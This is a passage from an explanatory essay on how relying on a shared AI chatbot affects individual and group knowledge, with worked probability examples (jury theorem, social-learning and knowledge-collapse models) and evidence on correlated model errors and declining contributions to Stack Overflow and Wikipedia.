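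Kelly's argument also has much less force for Ana than for the friends in the restaurant, who can add up the figures again. If Ana has only a vague memory that Rome is further north, she has no other evidence to check once her opinion and Ben's have cancelled out, so she should be about 50 percent confident. Christensen allowed an exception for wild answers. If a friend says that one share is larger than the whole bill, you can reasonably conclude that she is joking or has made a mistake. Ana could likewise dismiss Ben's answer if he put New York inside the Arctic Circle.

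When the chatbot agrees with Ana, her confidence should rise from 50 to 90 percent. The chatbot's agreement outweighs Ben's disagreement, but his disagreement is still a reason for doubt. If Ben had said nothing, her claim would have been 95 percent likely.

A third opinion can remove the doubt if it shows why one of the first two was wrong. Philosophers distinguish evidence that a claim is false from evidence that the grounds for it are bad, and Lange notes that either can justify withdrawing deference. Suppose the chatbot also explains why New York's cold winters are a poor guide to its latitude. If Ben based his answer only on the winters, and he can confirm the explanation, his answer no longer counts as evidence. Ana can then be 95 percent confident, and Ben should be too.

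The third opinion must also be independent of the first two. Lange cites a proposal by Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel that a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic system should ask another human for a second opinion. A chatbot that has read Ana's view in the question is less independent than that second doctor. The model in the earlier example, which gets 80 percent of geography questions right, agreed with the person typing 88 percent of the time when that person was right and 30 percent when they were wrong. If Ana types and the model agrees with her, the probability that she is right is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.30), or 75 percent. If it agrees with Ben instead, the probability that he is right is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.12), or 85 percent. A verdict against the person who typed the question therefore deserves more trust than one in their favour.

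The more harm a mistake would do, the more confident Ana and Ben need to be before they stop looking. Jäger notes that people choose their authorities more carefully when their lives are at stake, and Fallis gave similar advice about encyclopaedias. At 90 percent confidence, checking is worthwhile if a mistake would be more than ten times as bad as the trouble of checking. A mistake about whether Rome is further north than New York would do little harm, so Ana and Ben can accept the answer. If they had asked whether two medicines are safe to take together, a 10 percent chance of error would be a good reason to call the pharmacist.

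## What happens to a group's knowledge when everyone asks the same source

Ana and Ben can reasonably accept a chatbot's answer about Rome if it is right more often than they are. Millions of other people can reason the same way, and most of them will ask one of a few chatbots. Each of them is then more likely to be right. But the chatbot has become a common source, a single source that many people consult, so when it makes a mistake, they all make the same one.

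The French mathematician Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem shows why independent errors matter when a group votes on a question with two possible answers. If each member is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right more often than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

### A vote among 101 people

Suppose 101 people vote on whether Rome is further north than New York, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of being right. On average, about 61 vote correctly, and a majority needs only 51. The majority has about a 98 percent chance of being right.

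Now suppose all 101 ask the same chatbot, which is right 90 percent of the time, and vote as it tells them. Each person's chance of being right rises from 60 to 90 percent. But the 101 votes are now copies of one answer, so the majority's chance falls from 98 to 90 percent.

If only a share *d* of the group defers, the others can sometimes outvote a wrong answer. When the chatbot is wrong, a randomly chosen member is right with probability

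0.6(1 − *d*),

which falls below one half once *d* passes one sixth. Beyond that point, a very large group gets the question wrong whenever the chatbot does. In a group of 101 the change is more gradual.

| People who defer | Majority right when the chatbot is right | Majority right when it is wrong | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 5 | 99% | 93% | 99% |
| 17 | almost 100% | 49% | 95% |
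| 34 | almost 100% | under 1% | 90% |
| 101 | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The majority is right slightly more often when five people defer to the chatbot than when nobody does. The best way to combine independent votes is to weight each voter by the logarithm of their odds of being right. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, and a person who is right 60% of the time gets ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so the chatbot should count as much as about 5.4 people. Its answer therefore gets roughly the right weight when five people copy it, but far too much when 34 do.

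By the same arithmetic, four friends at a dinner table should accept the chatbot's answer even if all four disagree with it. Relying on a common source is therefore harmful in large groups, where the independent opinions combined would have been more accurate than the chatbot. But nobody in a large group has a personal reason to stop deferring, because doing so cuts their own accuracy from 90 to 60 percent and hardly changes the majority's.

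These numbers illustrate a simplified case in which equally well-informed people vote between two answers. The least realistic assumption is that people's errors were independent before they had chatbots, since they had already learned many of the same things from the same schoolbooks and newspapers.

### When people also listen to each other

People adjust their beliefs after hearing what others think. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied groups in which everyone starts with an independent, imprecise estimate of some quantity. In each round, every person replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to, possibly including their own.

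As long as the estimates settle down and everyone is connected, directly or through others, the whole group ends up with the same estimate. It equals

*s*₁*p*₁ + *s*₂*p*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*p*ₙ,

where *p*ᵢ is person *i*'s first estimate and *s*ᵢ is that person's influence. The influences add up to 1. Golub and Jackson proved that a large group reaches the truth if and only if the largest influence shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Independent errors cancel out when each has a tiny weight. But if one member keeps an influence of 0.3, then 30 percent of that member's error stays in the final belief, however many other people join.

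One of Golub and Jackson's examples resembles a chatbot with many users. Everyone else gives some weight *c* to a central member and the rest to their own estimate, while the central member gives a total weight δ to the others. The central member's influence is then *c*/(*c* + δ). If people give the central member 20 percent and it gives them 5 percent, its influence is 0.20/0.25, or 80 percent. If it gives no weight to anyone else, its influence is 100 percent, even when people give it very little weight.

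Suppose a group is estimating how much further north Rome is than New York. The true answer is about 130 kilometres, but the source they all consult always says 300. If each person moves their estimate a tenth of the way toward the source's answer in every round, about 90 percent of the gap is gone after 22 rounds. This happens even if the group's average was exactly right at the start.

Agreement is poor evidence that a group has found the truth. If everyone listens only to one person, they agree after a single round and share all of that person's errors.

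Golub and Jackson make an exception for leaders whose information is better than everyone else's combined. This condition is hard to meet. If 1,000 people make independent errors of typically about 300 kilometres, the error in their average is typically about 300/√1,000, or 9 kilometres. A source with a typical error of 30 kilometres would be ten times as accurate as any one of them, but its error would still be about three times that of their average. A chatbot might meet the condition on some questions, because it has learned from the writing of millions of people and can look things up.

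Chatbots do not ignore everyone, either. Companies retrain them on newer text, some of it by people who had asked a chatbot first. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, added this feedback to the same model of learning. Their AI blends its previous output *a* with a weighted average *m* of what people currently believe:

*a*(next) = ρ*a* + (1 − ρ)*m*.

In the model, people belong to a larger or a smaller group and listen mostly to their own. The researchers asked whether any way of weighting the two groups in the AI's training data would improve the final belief across a wide range of networks and levels of reliance on AI. Some weightings do if the AI updates slowly. If it updates fast enough (a low ρ), almost none do, because it keeps learning from beliefs it has just influenced.

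Too much text from the larger group also harms learning. If that group is twice the size of the other, the AI always makes learning worse once more than 80 percent of its training weight comes from the larger group. In the model, specialised AIs that each cover one topic always improve learning, and replacing them with a single general AI worsens it on at least one topic. That last result is partly built into the model, since each specialised AI learns only from the group with first-hand information on its topic.

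The model leaves out new evidence about the world. People get one piece of evidence at the start, and the AI's only input is what they believe. A chatbot that retrieves a table of latitudes can avoid this feedback loop, as long as somebody has measured the latitudes and keeps the table available.

### Models of knowledge collapse

Some researchers expect a common source to reduce what people know, as well as lead them to make the same mistakes. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, started from model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer parts of what they had learned. In an example he reproduces, researchers trained successive generations of a small model this way and gave each the same text about medieval church towers to continue. The ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

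Peterson asked whether people who rely on AI might lose rare knowledge too. His model represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and unusual ones in the tails. In each round, each of 25 people can pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample taken only from the middle, or do nothing. Public knowledge consists of the 100 most recent samples. People earn more when their sample brings public knowledge closer to the true curve, and they learn from earlier rounds which kind of sample is worth more.

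Peterson measured the distance between public knowledge and the true curve on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20 percent cheaper and 0.40 when they were half price. The distance was smaller when people noticed more quickly that unusual samples had become valuable.

Most of this effect depends on two assumptions. The first is how much the AI omits. In the default version, it omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which is more than 40 percent of the curve. The effect is minimal when it omits only what lies beyond two standard deviations. The second assumption is that each new generation believes current public knowledge is all there is. Without it, the tails still get thinner, but the loss doesn't grow over time.

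Nobody in Peterson's model learns anything false, because the AI's samples are all true, though ordinary. This kind of collapse would not affect knowledge of Rome's latitude, but it would threaten obscure ideas such as the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. However, a chatbot with retrieval omits less than Peterson assumed.

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) modelled why people might stop producing shared knowledge. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case at hand, such as a patient's symptoms. People study their own case for their own benefit, but this also adds a little to shared knowledge. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug may post the solution online. If an AI gives good advice about the case, people study less and so add less to shared knowledge.

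General knowledge also goes out of date. If *X* is its precision and *E* is everyone's total effort, then

1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + λ*E*) + Σ²,

where λ is how much effort adds to shared knowledge and Σ² is how much the world changes between one period and the next. Knowing about your own case is worthless in this model without general knowledge, so a fall in *X* makes effort less rewarding, which reduces *X* further.

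The outcome depends on how strongly people respond to a smaller reward for effort. Let ε be the percentage by which effort falls when the reward falls by 1 percent. If ε is below 4, a more accurate AI lowers the stock of general knowledge, but the stock settles above zero. If ε is above 4, the stock can fall to zero, and once the AI is accurate enough, it does so from any starting point. An ε of 4 is a strong response, since a 10 percent cut in the reward would reduce effort by about a third (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34).

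*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar did not measure ε. It also objects to their assumption that AI can't create general knowledge, which is becoming harder to defend. They relax this assumption in an extension, where AI produces some general knowledge by itself and general knowledge collapses to a level above zero. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, so older people can't teach younger ones what they know. Each generation does still inherit the shared stock of knowledge.

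The equation gives a reason not to worry about many everyday disputes. Rome's latitude doesn't change, so Σ² is zero, *X*(next) equals *X* + λ*E*, and knowledge can't decline even if nobody makes any effort. The model fits subjects that change, such as software, medicine and the news.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar suggest making AI advice deliberately less precise so that people keep learning. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* considers this mostly unworkable, for political reasons and because companies compete on accuracy. A less awkward remedy would be to support institutions such as Wikipedia, since better ways of pooling what people find out always raise welfare in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model.

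People can also stop copying an AI when its answers fail. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, a puzzle from the study of cultural evolution. Copying others takes less effort than finding things out, but it works only if somebody is still finding things out. As copying spreads, the copied information becomes more outdated, until people who copy do no better than people who learn for themselves, and the population is no better off on average. Collins and colleagues added an AI that learns from the population's average, and the paradox remained. It disappeared when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after a copied answer failed.

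This remedy requires people to notice the failure. Travelers discover a wrong train time at the station, but Ana and Ben could believe a wrong answer about Rome for the rest of their lives. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to distrust a misleading assistant only when the researchers told them the correct answers.

### Is a second chatbot a second opinion?

Different chatbots often make the same mistakes, so a group whose members use different ones still faces some of the danger of a common source. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time. Random errors would have matched a third of the time, because each question had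 three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

Models from the same company shared more errors. But accurate models also tended to choose the same wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. The most accurate chatbots, which people have most reason to consult, may therefore be the least independent of one another.

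The 60 percent figure covers only cases where both models are wrong, so it doesn't show how often that happens. That frequency matters more for Ana and Ben, because when a question has only two possible answers, two models that get it wrong must give the same answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gives some evidence of how often models fail together. All 37 models in the study got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 did. Some of these cases could be mistakes in the answer key, and the models are old, but so many shared failures would be very unlikely if the models' errors were independent.

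Suppose two chatbots are each right 90 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, both are right 81 percent of the time and both are wrong 1 percent of the time, so when they agree, they are right 99 percent of the time (0.81/0.82). But if each is wrong half the time when the other is wrong, both are right 85 percent of the time and both are wrong 5 percent of the time, so when they agree, they are right 94 percent of the time (0.85/0.90). In that case, a user who gets the same answer from a second chatbot should be 94 percent confident in it, up from 90, though she might have expected 99.

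A second chatbot is more useful when it disagrees. In this example, it exposes half of the first one's errors, so Ana knows to look elsewhere. When it agrees, she learns little, because both can be wrong in the same way. Grok and ChatGPT, for instance, both placed the video of the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv.

Asking one chatbot to grade another's answer has the same weakness. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. It overrated models from its own company even more.

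*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) presents variety among models as a protection against collapse. Kim, Garg and colleagues' results suggest that counting brands doesn't measure this variety. Two chatbots with different names may have learned from much the same text.

### Fewer different arguments

People in a dispute also need reasons, and chatbots seem to offer a narrower range of them than people do. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in *The New York Times* with essays by five leading models on the same questions. It found that 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'.

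One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers also argued this. Others wrote about advertising, religious purification or how ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures.

Asking the models to make their essays as different as possible helped only partly. A typical model then produced about half of the distinct human arguments. All five together produced 74 percent, including nearly every argument that several people had made but only 68 percent of those that a single writer had made. This resembles the loss of the tails in Peterson's model, although it shows what models write, not what their readers end up knowing.

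The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The newspaper invited its contributors, and an editor putting together a debate has good reason to choose people who disagree. The researchers also reduced each model's essays to one representative argument, which would tend to leave out its more unusual ones. They measured variety rather than accuracy, so some of the unique human arguments may have been bad.

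*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) analysed 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025 and found that AI answers varied less than traditional results in every category of information. On a question with one right answer, such as the latitude of Rome, less variety is an improvement if every answer is correct. But the study also found that AI search cited fewer highly credible sources and more sources of low credibility, so better evidence doesn't explain the uniformity.

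Variety in a group's answers matters most while a question is still open. While Grok was giving the wrong location for the Minab video, a reporter had already posted the right one. A group in which everyone repeats the most common answer is slow to find the one person who has the right answer. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) raises the related concern that a few widely used models can also influence which topics people notice, giving more power to the companies that own them.

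### Fewer people writing things down

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model predicts that people will contribute less to shared sources as AI gets better at answering their questions. The clearest example is Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* cites a 25 percent fall in knowledge sharing there. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar consider 2024 work by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues strong evidence that people left because they could get the same help from AI.

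A 2025 study of Wikipedia by Lyu and colleagues found that people read and wrote less in the areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute for an article. This pattern makes AI a more likely cause than a general loss of interest in Wikipedia, which should affect all subjects alike. Volunteers on X also wrote fewer Community Notes after Grok arrived, though the evidence that Grok caused the decline is weaker.

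Activity on Stack Overflow can fall without any loss of public knowledge, as when a programmer asks a chatbot something the site answered ten years ago. The public does lose knowledge when the problem is new, because the solution stays in a private conversation where the next person can't find it. A total for the whole site doesn't separate these cases. A fall of a quarter also doesn't show whether ε is above 4, since nobody knows how much the reward for contributing fell.

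Chatbots depend on these contributions. Grok's answers about the fake airport video improved once it could cite a Community Note, and most of the chatbot errors Full Fact recorded came before it published its fact-checks. A chatbot that draws readers and volunteers away from the sites it relies on could therefore become less accurate about new events, even if the model behind it improves.

### The case for a common source

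The jury theorem also works in reverse. If most people believe that old window glass has flowed downwards, each person may be right about it only 40 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 such people is right about 2 percent of the time. More discussion among them won't help much. But suppose a share *d* of them defers to a chatbot that has the right answer. A randomly chosen member is then right with probability

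*d* + 0.4(1 − *d*),

which passes one half once *d* passes one sixth. This is the same threshold as before. The amount of deference that lets a chatbot's error take over a well-informed group also lets its correct answer rescue a misinformed one.

So one good shared source is better than many bad separate ones, and on many questions the separate ones are bad. The majority's accuracy also matters less in everyday life than the theorem suggests, because people who look up a fact usually act on it individually. If 101 people each look up whether a mushroom is edible, anyone who wrongly concludes that it is could be poisoned, even if the majority is right.

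Another argument for a common source is that people cooperate more easily when they believe the same things. If everyone in a village sets their watch by the church clock, they arrive at meetings together even when the clock is five minutes slow, but they are all late for a train that runs on the correct time. A shared belief is enough when people only have to coordinate with one another, but it also has to be true when they deal with something outside the group, such as a railway or a disease.

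Competition between chatbots would reduce the risk that everyone is wrong together, but it would also create disagreement. Suppose half a town asks one chatbot and half asks another, each is right 90 percent of the time, and each question has two possible answers. If the chatbots' errors are independent, the whole town would be wrong on 1 percent of questions, compared with 10 percent if everyone used the same chatbot, but the two halves would get different answers on 18 percent.

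| | Everyone right | Everyone wrong | Town divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Two, with independent errors | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| Two, sharing half their errors | 85% | 5% | 10% |

Individual accuracy is 90 percent in every row. The second chatbot improves the town's knowledge only if disagreement leads people to check, as Leila might check a textbook when her teacher and her chatbot disagree. People are less likely to check when they choose their chatbot by party, as some users of Grok and Perplexity seem to, because each side already expects the other's chatbot to be wrong. Two partisan chatbots could then leave people more divided, and both sides more confident, than a single one would. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

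Sources that specialise by subject would avoid part of this problem. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues found an advantage in having separate sources for separate topics, and people of both parties can use the same atlas and medicines database. A chatbot that refers users to such sources replaces them less than one that only gives the answer.

A small group can also keep its members' answers independent by having everyone write one down before anyone asks the chatbot. Suppose ten friends, each right 60 percent of the time, do this, and eight write "Rome" while two write "New York". The chatbot, which is right 90 percent of the time, then answers "New York". The six extra votes for Rome multiply its odds by 1.5⁶, or about 11, and the chatbot's answer divides them by 9. Rome is still slightly more likely, at about 56 percent, so the friends should check an atlas. If they had asked the chatbot first,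 they might never have learned that eight of them disagreed with it.
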